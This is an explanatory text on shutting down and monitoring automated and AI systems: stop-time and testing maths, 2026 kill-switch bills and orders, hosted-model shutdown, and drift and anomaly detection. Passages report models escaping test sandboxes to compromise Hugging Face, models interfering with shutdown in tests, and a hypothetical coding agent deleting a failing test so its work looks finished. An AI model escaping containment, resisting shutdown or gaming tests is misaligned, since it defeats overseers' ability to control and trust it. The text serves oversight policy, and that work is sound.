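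Suppose a faulty update at the bank goes unnoticed for ten working days. At 400 applications a day, that exposes about 4,000 decisions to the fault, although not all of them will be wrong. If a manager then takes an hour to decide to stop the system, about 50 more decisions are exposed, and the ten minutes engineers need to cut its access add another 8. An instant shutdown button would therefore reduce the number of exposed decisions by only 8 out of about 4,058. Detecting the fault after two days instead of ten would reduce it by 3,200, so the bank should spend its money on better alarms first.

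By contrast, a halt that took ten minutes to carry out would allow almost 900,000 trades at Knight's average rate. Knight's staff saw the position growing when the market opened, so they probably spent little of the 45 minutes detecting the problem. They seem to have spent most of it working out what to do.

In a Cloudflare outage on 5 December 2025, diagnosing the fault and deciding to reverse it took much longer than the reversal. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers made a faulty change at 08:47, and automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. The engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal a minute later. Detection took about 3 minutes, diagnosis and the decision about 21, and the reversal about 1, so halving the reversal time would have saved about 30 seconds out of 25 minutes.

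A regulator can use the formula in reverse to set a deadline. If it decides that a fault should affect no more than 200 of the bank's decisions, the bank has half a working day to detect the fault, decide and halt the system. The bank could gain time by holding letters and payments for one working day, which would let it correct the latest 400 decisions before they affected anyone.

The formula assumes a constant rate and counts every decision equally. Knight's losses also depended on how prices moved, and one wrong refusal may do far more harm than another. The formula is still useful for deciding which delay to shorten.

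### Failure on demand and test intervals

A stop button can be broken for months without anyone noticing, because nobody needs it while the system works normally. Safety engineers measure this risk as the probability of failure on demand, or PFD, which is the chance that the stop fails when someone uses it. For a stop that engineers test at regular intervals,

PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of failures that go undetected until a test, and T is the time between tests. A failure is about equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

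Suppose the bank updates its software 24 times a year, and each update has a 2% chance of breaking the stop without anyone noticing. That gives λ = 0.48 failures a year. If the bank tests the stop once a year, the PFD is about 0.48 × 1 / 2 = 24%. The formula overstates the risk somewhat when failures are this common. A more exact calculation gives 21%, which means the stop would fail in about one emergency in five. With monthly tests, the PFD falls to 0.48 × (1/12) / 2 = 2%.

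These failures come from updates rather than wear, so the bank should also test the stop immediately after each update. Similarly, the EU trading rules require firms to have a method for testing algorithms before deployment or a substantial update, in addition to the yearly tests. This method must include making sure that staff can switch an algorithm off in stressed markets.

The formula also assumes that each test finds every failure, which is often untrue. The Cloudflare outage began when engineers used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool. They had used the switch several times before and followed a written procedure, but they had never applied it to that type of rule. This time, the switch triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, causing errors for customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

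Suppose the bank's monthly test finds 90% of failures and a full rehearsal once a year finds the rest. The PFD is then about 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 24% = 4.2%. The 10% of failures that the monthly test misses add more to this figure than the other 90%. The bank should therefore vary its tests, for example by stopping the system during a busy hour, during an update and while the usual login service is down.

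The speed of an emergency stop makes testing more important. Cloudflare's switch used a system that sent changes to every server within seconds, so the error spread just as fast. The company now rolls out most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if problems appear. Engineers can't roll out an emergency stop gradually without letting the fault continue on the remaining servers, so they have to find its bugs beforehand.

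IEEE 7009, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2024), could help regulators specify these tests. StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* describes the standard's procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. A regulator could require a minimum grade, but one certificate would not show that the stop still worked after the bank's next update. The regulator should also ask for dated results from live tests. Each ten-minute monthly test would delay only about eight applications.

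## Government power to order an AI model shut down

The bank can stop its own loan system because it controls the server. If its chatbot runs on a model hosted by an AI company, the bank can disconnect the chatbot, but only the AI company can stop the model for everyone. Since 2024, lawmakers have proposed several ways to make sure AI companies can stop their models and to let a government order them to do so.

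### California's "full shutdown" duty

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, mainly covered AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the bill's summary on LegiPlex, a legislation database. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and every copy or derived version that the developer controlled. The duty would therefore have applied to a model that had no customers yet, but not to copies on other people's computers.

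Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the cost threshold because smaller, cheaper models might be just as dangerous. The frontier AI law he signed a year later relies on published safety plans and incident reports and imposes no shutdown duty.

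### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an existing law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so in practice the order shut the models down worldwide.

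Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #77* that the government was worried about what the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, could do in cyberattacks. By the time they wrote in July, it had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess the model. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

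The government has some power to take a model offline, but export law is a poor fit because it controls who receives a technology. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so law-abiding Americans lost access too. If it had been able to check, an American criminal could have kept using the models. Rozenshtein mainly objects that no coherent legal framework defines when the government may use this power or what standard it must meet.

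### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House on 23 July 2026. It would let homeland security officials order a company to shut down a model that puts lives or the economy at risk (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). The table summarises the 13 July text of the bill that Lieu's office published (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *AI Kill Switch Act*). "Inference" means running a trained model to produce output.

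| Part of the bill | What the text says |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Computing used in development would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that offer such a model to others through a hosted service or similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Required capabilities | Stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down |
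| Reporting | Within 15 days of learning of a covered incident |
| Order | The Secretary of Homeland Security decides, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| After the order | The company preserves the model's weights and operating data, notifies users and confirms that it has complied, and the department verifies this |
| Appeal | 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, 5 days for an answer and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court |
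| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violations involving an emergency order |

The revenue test could exempt the newest models because it counts revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a single model, one released in February 2027 would fall outside the Act until January 2028, however much it earned in between. If the phrase also covers earlier large models, an established company would have duties from the first day but a new one would not. The Secretary must update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year, and could close this gap by rule.

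Under the bill, the Secretary only has to consider requiring a graduated response. Its possible steps include slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) overstates this provision by saying the bill would establish a graduated response, from a slowdown to a full shutdown. An emergency order, however, must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

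The Secretary can issue an order only after a "covered incident", which can take four forms:

- Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
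- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

These categories set very different standards. An agent that mistakenly causes nine deaths and $90 million in damage does not reach the damage threshold. But a coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its work looks finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and on a literal reading that alone would allow an order. The incident must also have already occurred, so an official with good evidence that a model is about to cause a disaster would have to rely on some earlier concealment or unintended goal. She could probably find one, because the unintended-goal category is so broad.

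A more serious weakness is that the bill doesn't require a company to test its shutdown mechanism before an emergency, so an untested mechanism can stay broken for months. The department checks compliance after an order, through audits, operating data, inspections or other forensic review. The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tests its mechanism may discover the defect only when the order arrives. It could then fail to shut down the model, repair the mechanism four weeks later and argue that it had committed no violation.

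The department could reduce this risk by using its power to demand documents, for instance to get dated test results. It must also publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days of enactment, although its binding rule is due at 90 days. A better bill would put the testing duty in the statute and exclude emergency orders from the 30-day allowance.

The maximum penalty of $20 million a day would take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model would lose all of it after defying an order for 25 days. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the fine would cost about 15% of revenue for each day it kept the model running. The largest companies would probably be more threatened by the Secretary's power to refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to intervene.

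### The gap around testing

Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models escaped the environment meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target the company.

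But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this mismatch and adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. It cites Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), which reports that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. Lieu's office instead names GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if that model was available to outside users at the time, the testing exclusion could still apply.

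A lawyer could counter that the test ended once the models left the controlled environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in such an environment. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define. A court might accept either argument, which is an odd ambiguity in a bill that responds to this incident.

Some exclusion for testing makes sense because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report every success to the government might test less. The bill could exempt a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment. OpenAI ran these evaluations with reduced safeguards to measure the full cyber risk, so a reliable way to stop the model may be especially important during a test. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even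 stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. SB 1047's duty would have applied during testing because it began before training.

The bill probably does not address the problem behind the Anthropic restrictions, although Lieu's office says it does. Officials acted because of what those models could do, and a dangerous capability alone is not a covered incident.

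### Where the proposals stand

In late November 2026 the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. He joins the House Democratic leadership that month, which should help him if he has to reintroduce it.

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Republican Senator John Kennedy, would require AI companies to build an emergency off switch for superintelligent models, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that in mid-September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, arguing that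 Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology. The Senate has therefore not voted on the bill's merits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted it among three Senate AI bills with no timetable for a vote.

A third federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, exists only as an outline that three House members released on 19 November. It would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Unlike Lieu's bill, that wording does not require an incident to happen first.

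Newsom now supports going further than the bill he vetoed. On 18 November his administration recommended giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would need verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that developers of large systems would have to show they can shut a model down, and that the state could use its power if a company refused to contain a system itself. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

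Requiring companies to demonstrate a shutdown is the best idea in these proposals because it would expose a broken switch before anyone needed it. Its value will depend on details missing from the governor's announcement, such as how quickly the model must stop and whether the demonstration must cover every site. Without such requirements, a company could pass by stopping one test server in front of an inspector. The plan to license auditors could help if the auditors choose the conditions of the demonstration.

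None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". However, the FRONTIER Act, a federal House bill on oversight of the most capable models, would as introduced stop states from adding new duties on audits and incident reports, and California would need those reports to know when to act. One of the bill's sponsors published an outline on 19 November that would keep stronger state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no revised text had followed.

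In the UK, a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add a shutdown power to a law about the security of networks and essential services. Because the Bill brings large data centres under regulation, the power could apply to the data centre where a model runs even if the developer is abroad. It could do little about a model that serves British users from another country.

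### What "off" means for a hosted model

An order to shut down a model is ambiguous because a hosted model runs as many copies on servers in several places, and its developer may also be training the next version. Shutting down the copies in one place leaves the others running, and training can continue even after every copy is shut down.

| What the company stops | What can continue |
|---|---|
| One account or pattern of use | Everyone else's use, and the same person's use through another account |
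| All user access | The company's own internal use, and tasks that agents have already started |
| Inference | Payments, messages or programs that an agent has already set in motion, and training |
| Agents' credentials, meaning the passwords and keys they use to reach other systems | Conversations, and any agent with a credential that the company missed |
| Training jobs | Versions already in use |
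| Hardware | Copies on other hardware |

If a bank's AI agent has already queued 30 payments when the AI company stops running the model, the bank's payment program will still send them. A complete shutdown therefore has to include the systems an agent has been using, many of which belong to the AI company's customers.

Some commercial products already offer finer control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so none of these steps should depend on the model's cooperation.

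Running a model at many sites makes the service more reliable but harder to stop. Suppose a model runs at 20 sites, each with a 99% chance of carrying out a stop order. If failures are independent, the chance that all 20 stop is 0.99 to the power of 20, or 82%, which leaves an 18% chance that at least one continues. To be 99% sure of stopping them all, the company would need each site to have a 99.95% chance of stopping. If only some sites stop, ordinary traffic management may treat them as broken and send their users to a site that is still running.

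One solution is to design every server to stop unless it regularly receives a "continue" message, as could be done with the bank's loan server. When the company received a shutdown order, it would stop sending the messages, so even a server that had lost contact would stop.

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, proposed building a version of this power into AI chips. The chips would need a valid operating licence to work, so an expired licence could disable them even if the company that owned them refused to comply. This would be a much stronger power than ordering a developer to cut off users' access, but it would work only on chips built with the mechanism, not on those already in use.

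OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company's central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI described the system after a research model gained limited internet access, which led the company to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

The 35 seconds cover halting the output of a job, which is narrower than withdrawing a public service from every user at every site, and they begin only once somebody has given the order. In a job with 1,000 agents that each take one action every five seconds, the agents would take up to 7,000 actions during the halt. If staff needed half an hour to notice the problem and decide to halt the job, the agents would already have taken 360,000. A government order would add time for officials to learn of the incident, consult each other and contact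 the company. Lieu's bill allows 15 days for reporting, which is far too long for an emergency, and even California's proposed 48 hours would be better suited to an investigation.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that a shutdown could hurt people who depend on the model. The bank could answer customers by phone for a week, but a hospital that used the same model to sort urgent referrals might have no quick substitute. Bureau of AI calls an order "a paper control" if nobody has mapped its effects on dependent systems. Lieu's bill partly addresses this objection by requiring the Secretary to consider backups, earlier versions and the risk to critical infrastructure, and by requiring the company to notify users where practicable.

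Fallback plans may not be enough when many organisations rely on one supplier. If 50 lenders plan to use temporary staff when the same model is shut down, they will all be trying to hire in the same week. Regulators that require each lender to have a fallback should also check whether the fallbacks could work at the same time.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, arguing that a switch would bring about the disaster it was supposed to prevent. The most plausible danger of this kind is an attack on the switch itself. A proposal for remotely renewed chip licences, as summarised on Slashdot in 2024, warns that criminals could target such a mechanism. This is a strong reason for caution about remote control of chips, but a weaker objection to Lieu's bill, under which the Secretary sends an order to a company instead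 of operating a switch.

Some campaigners want the government to have a switch that can shut down AI models. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that a regulator may need to stop several companies' models at once and has no infrastructure for doing so. It also warns that a developer that spots a serious fault in a rival's system could take hours or days to reach the right people. This delay is a real problem, but verified contacts at each company, available at all hours and tested in regular drills, would remove much of it without creating a central switch that attackers could seize.

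Critics also fear that a government would use the power for political ends. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. In 2026, the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic, and a federal judge found that this was likely unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful*.

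Lieu's bill contains some protection against this, since the Secretary must report each order to Congress and the company can go to court. She must also consult two officials, but both belong to the administration and she does not need their agreement. An order stays in force while the company asks for reconsideration, and the request counts as refused if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the model. Officials could in principle keep a disfavoured company's main product offline while the case went through the courts. An order that lapsed after a week unless a judge extended it would still allow a fast response and be much harder to abuse.

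Supporters can reply that the June order to Anthropic involved even fewer safeguards. If the government will use whatever law is available, a statute that defines incidents, requires proportionate measures and allows orders to be challenged in court is an improvement. This is a good argument for passing some law, but Congress would also have to stop officials from using export controls to avoid the new procedure, which the bill does not do.

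It is also unclear when a shutdown would be justified. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers this dangerously unclear, along with who would trigger a shutdown and what it would turn off. "Emergency", in California's recommendations, and "serious and immediate danger", in the SAFE AI Act outline, both leave much to the judgment of the official in charge. A precise list can leave too little discretion, as the testing exclusion in Lieu's bill shows. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident, preserved in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, took a middle course by requiring an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Lawmakers could combine that general test with a few observable examples. Bureau of AI suggests one example, a model acting outside its test environment, which would have covered the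 Hugging Face breach.

Open-weight models are the hardest to shut down, because an order can stop the developer's own service but not the copies people have already downloaded. A developer that published weights and sold no hosted service would probably fall outside Lieu's bill. The Secretary must consider how companies make weights available when updating the definitions, so a later rule could include such developers, but it could not remove the copies already downloaded. The same problem arises when someone steals the weights of a model its developer meant to keep private.

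A government could still order large hosting companies to stop running an open-weight model. If five of these companies handled 90% of the model's use, the order would cut off most ordinary users within hours. The remaining 10% would include anyone with a reason to expect the order, such as a criminal group that had bought its own hardware. Shutdown powers are therefore much more useful for containing a fault in an open-weight model, which most users will want to avoid, than for stopping deliberate misuse.

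Before publishing the weights of one of these models, a developer could offer it only through its own servers for perhaps six months, while outside testers and ordinary users looked for dangerous behaviour. The developer could still turn the model off during that time. A regulator that wanted to keep the ability to have a model shut down would have to set conditions for publishing the weights, because afterwards there may be nobody it can order to shut the model down.

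## Detecting anomalies and drift in a running system

An emergency stop helps only once someone knows something is wrong. In the earlier example, the bank's faulty update ran for ten working days before anyone noticed, and nearly all the decisions exposed to the fault were made in that time. Anomaly detection is meant to shorten this delay.

| What the detector looks for | Example at the bank | Data it needs | How soon it can react |
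|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual single input | A low earner asks for a large loan | The application and a set of past ones | Before the decision |
| Gradual drift in the data | Scores get lower each month | A recent batch and a reference batch, without outcomes | Days to weeks |
| Falling accuracy | More approved borrowers default | Decisions whose correct answer the bank knows | When the answers arrive, which takes months for defaults |
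| Suspicious pattern of use | One device submits 60 applications with slightly different incomes | Records that link requests to accounts, devices and times | Minutes to days |

A bank that buys a single "anomaly detector" may be covering only one of these rows.

### Unusual single inputs

A range check looks at one value at a time, so it misses strange combinations. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a whole application lies from past ones, allowing for the way values normally move together:

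d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of the applicant's values, μ is the list of past averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and how the values vary together. With only two values, the formula becomes

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

where a and b are the numbers of standard deviations each value lies from its average, and ρ is the correlation between the two values.

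Suppose past applicants earned $50,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $20,000, and asked to borrow $20,000, with a standard deviation of $8,000. People who earn more usually borrow more, and the correlation is 0.8. An applicant who earns $70,000 and wants $28,000 is one standard deviation above average on both values, so d² is about 1.1. Another applicant wants the same amount but earns only $30,000. Neither of her values is unusual alone, but d² is 10. If the data follow a normal distribution, d² exceeds 7.8 for only 2% of ordinary applications, so the bank could send any application above that to staff.

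In practice the 2% may be wrong. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for comparing detectors of unfamiliar inputs, lists this distance's main weaknesses as its sensitivity to the covariance estimate and its assumption that the data form a roughly elliptical cloud. Incomes don't fit that assumption, because a few people earn far more than everyone else. The bank should therefore set the threshold by counting how many past applications exceed it.

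The detector can also miss errors and flag accurate applications. If someone requests $36,000 and mistakenly enters her $9,000 income as $90,000, both the request and the entered income are two standard deviations above average, and d² is only 4.4. The detector would miss her mistake, but it would probably flag a surgeon who accurately reported a very high income.

For images or free text, developers can measure the same distance between a neural network's internal values instead. They can also use an energy score, which *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) defines as

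E(x) = −T × log Σ exp(f_c(x) / T)

where f_c(x) is the network's raw score for class c and T is a constant, often 1. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy. With two classes and raw scores of 6 and 1, the energy is about −6.0, while scores of 0.5 and 0.3 give −1.1. This is cheap to compute, but it relies on the network's own scores, so a strange input that produces a high score for the wrong class can pass unnoticed.

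### Gradual drift in the data

Drift can leave every single application looking normal, so a detector has to compare batches. Lenders often use the population stability index, or PSI. The bank divides its scores into bins and compares the share of applications in each bin with the share in a reference period:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is bin i's share of the reference scores and aᵢ is its share of the recent scores. The two factors always have the same sign, so bins cannot cancel each other out. In this invented example, each bin holds a fifth of the reference scores.

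| Bin | Reference | March | June | Contribution to June's PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 20% | 28% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Second lowest | 20% | 24% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Second highest | 20% | 16% | 12% | 0.041 |
| Highest scores | 20% | 12% | 8% | 0.110 |
| **PSI** | | **0.084** | **0.246** | |

A common industry threshold is 0.2, so the bank would get an alarm in June but not in March, although by March the lowest bin already held 40% more applicants than usual. The threshold is a convention and isn't based on how much a shift of that size harms borrowers.

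Small batches cause false alarms because the shares vary by chance. With B bins and n recent applications, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (B − 1)/n, assuming a much larger reference batch. With ten bins and 400 applications, the average is about 0.02, which is harmless. But if the bank computes a daily PSI for its 40 self-employed applicants, the average is about 0.23, and the alarm would go off on most days even without drift.

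Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, found an even sharper effect. He simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public dataset of adult incomes with 14 features, drawing every daily batch from the reference data so that any alarm was false. Across five random seeds, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on an average of 29 days with 100 records, 12.2 with 150 and 1.6 with 200. With larger batches, it raised almost no alarms.

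Singh then shifted people's ages by 5 to 20 years to test which methods detected the change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, detected up to 90% of the drift days and gave false alarms on fewer than one day in 30. Maximum mean discrepancy, a more complicated method, also had very few false alarms and would have satisfied a regulator who required only that, but at its default settings it detected almost none of the drift.

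PSI also cannot distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) separates virtual drift, in which the mix of inputs changes, from real drift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. If the bank advertises to students, scores may fall, raising PSI, while each score still predicts repayment correctly. In a recession, people with the same incomes and scores may default twice as often, but PSI would stay at zero.

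### Falling accuracy

To find real drift, the bank needs decisions whose correct answers it knows. Suppose experienced staff recheck 40 randomly chosen automatic decisions a day, which takes about 13 hours of work, and normally find that 5% are wrong, or two a day. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the excess errors:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of errors on day t, and k is an allowance. The total starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold h. To detect a doubling of the error rate from two a day to four, the bank might set k at 3, halfway between the two rates, and h at 8. If staff find 3, 5, 4, 6 and 5 errors on five successive days, the total goes 0, 2, 3, 6, 8 and triggers the alarm on the fifth day. None of those days is alarming alone, since even six errors would occur by chance about once in 72 days.

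The threshold sets the trade-off between delay and false alarms. If the error rate doubles, a threshold of 8 triggers an alarm after about eight working days on average. With a steady 5% error rate, it produces a false alarm about once in 2,800 working days, or 11 years. Lowering the threshold to 5 shortens the average delay to about five days but produces a false alarm roughly once a year. The bank could probably accept one unnecessary investigation a year.

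Published comparisons do not show one best method. Iovine and Ziffer's team tested ten drift detectors, including CUSUM, at their default settings on 16 datasets. ADWIN, which compares recent results with older ones over a window of changing length, found drift most often but was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM had fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. Most detectors did worse on gradual drift than on sudden changes. The team acknowledges that better settings might have changed the ranking.

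A detector's performance also depends on the model whose errors it monitors. On one stream with gradual drift, DDM averaged 238,456 records between false alarms when it monitored one simple model and 1,408 when it monitored another. A supplier's test of a detector on another model is therefore weak evidence of how the detector will perform on the bank's model.

### When outcomes arrive months late

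Staff can recheck whether a decision followed from the information available, but they cannot know whether the borrower will repay. If the model starts failing in January and the bank waits 12 months to see who defaults, the bank will not have a complete default rate for the January loans until the following January. It will have decided another 100,000 applications by then.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) measured the effect of such delays with a simulated classifier that received 300 records a day. Its precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Monitors that did not use outcomes gave no reliable signal. They tested 22 features at each step and occasionally raised alerts even before the drift. An alarm based on precision went off soon after the decline began if outcomes arrived immediately, and several steps later if they took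 a week. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health care, it never went off during the simulation.

In the meantime, the bank can estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If 1,000 approved borrowers each have a predicted 95% chance of repaying, the bank would expect about 50 defaults. But if a recession doubles actual defaults to 100 while the predictions stay at 95%, the estimate remains 50. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) identifies this as the main weakness of a widely used open-source method, because the method needs accurate probabilities and drift makes them inaccurate.

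Early missed payments are a better substitute. Somebody who misses the first payment has not necessarily defaulted, but the bank learns about it within weeks, and the data comes from borrowers rather than from the model. The bank could run a CUSUM chart on missed first payments and use past loans to check how well they predict default. It would still have to allow for drift in that relationship, for example if a new payment system caused people to miss payments by accident.

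### Suspicious patterns of use

A fraudster who wants to find out which income gets a loan approved can submit the same application 60 times with small changes. Each version may pass every other check, so the bank must link applications by device, address or bank account to notice the pattern. It could then hold applications from any device that submits more than ten in an hour, although a shared library computer would trigger the same rule.

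AI developers face a harder version of this problem because a user can split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions and spread them over several accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have closed for misuse such as fraud and hacking. These reports show what to look for, but they cover only the cases a company caught, so readers can't use them to calculate the share it missed. A company that reports more cases may also simply have looked harder.

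### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 100 of the bank's 100,000 yearly applications are real anomalies. A detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It raises 95 correct alarms and 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 false ones, or 2,093 in total. About 4.5% of the alarms (95/2,093) are real. As with the content filter's refusals, most alarms are mistakes because normal cases are far more common.

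The table uses invented error rates to compare two ways of improving this. The higher threshold catches 80% of anomalies and flags 0.2% of normal applications. The second check examines only the flagged applications. It confirms 95% of the real anomalies among them and clears 95% of the false alarms.

| Design | Anomalies caught | Anomalies missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
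| Original detector | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Higher threshold | 80 | 20 | 200 | 29% |
| Original detector and second check | 90 | 10 | 100 | 47% |

The second check does better on both kinds of error here because it uses new information, such as payroll records. If it relied on the same typed income as the detector, it might clear only half the false alarms. Staff would then face 999 false alarms and 90 real ones, so only about 8% would be real.

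A detector can be acceptable even if few of its alarms are real. The original detector raises about eight alarms a day, which staff could check in under three hours at 20 minutes each. Whether they would keep checking carefully after weeks of false alarms is a separate question.

Repeated testing adds to the problem, because a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each day has a 64% chance of raising at least one in 20 working days, assuming the days are independent. *What Changed?* (2026) warns that repeating an ordinary test is invalid for continuous monitoring, and tries a method based on betting. The detector starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true and the odds are fair, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the bank keeps monitoring. The method raised no false alarms in the tests but took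 20% longer to detect drift. Because the tests included only ten runs of each type of data stream, the lack of false alarms is less convincing than the mathematical guarantee.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals adopted this detector before outsiders had tested it widely. A 2021 external validation drew attention to how poorly the first version could perform. According to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, earlier research on admitted patients found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, it would miss 67 of every 100 patients with sepsis and raise about 242 false alerts.

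*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies of the model. The model's pooled AUROC was 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUROC is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It beat the old version at all four, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. However, the score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a single national threshold would have produced very different results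 from site to site.

The results also illustrate the base-rate problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 20% of flagged patients developed sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, even though the model had its best AUROC at MetroHealth (0.92, versus 0.85 in Oregon). Sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients, which more than offset the model's lower AUROC there.

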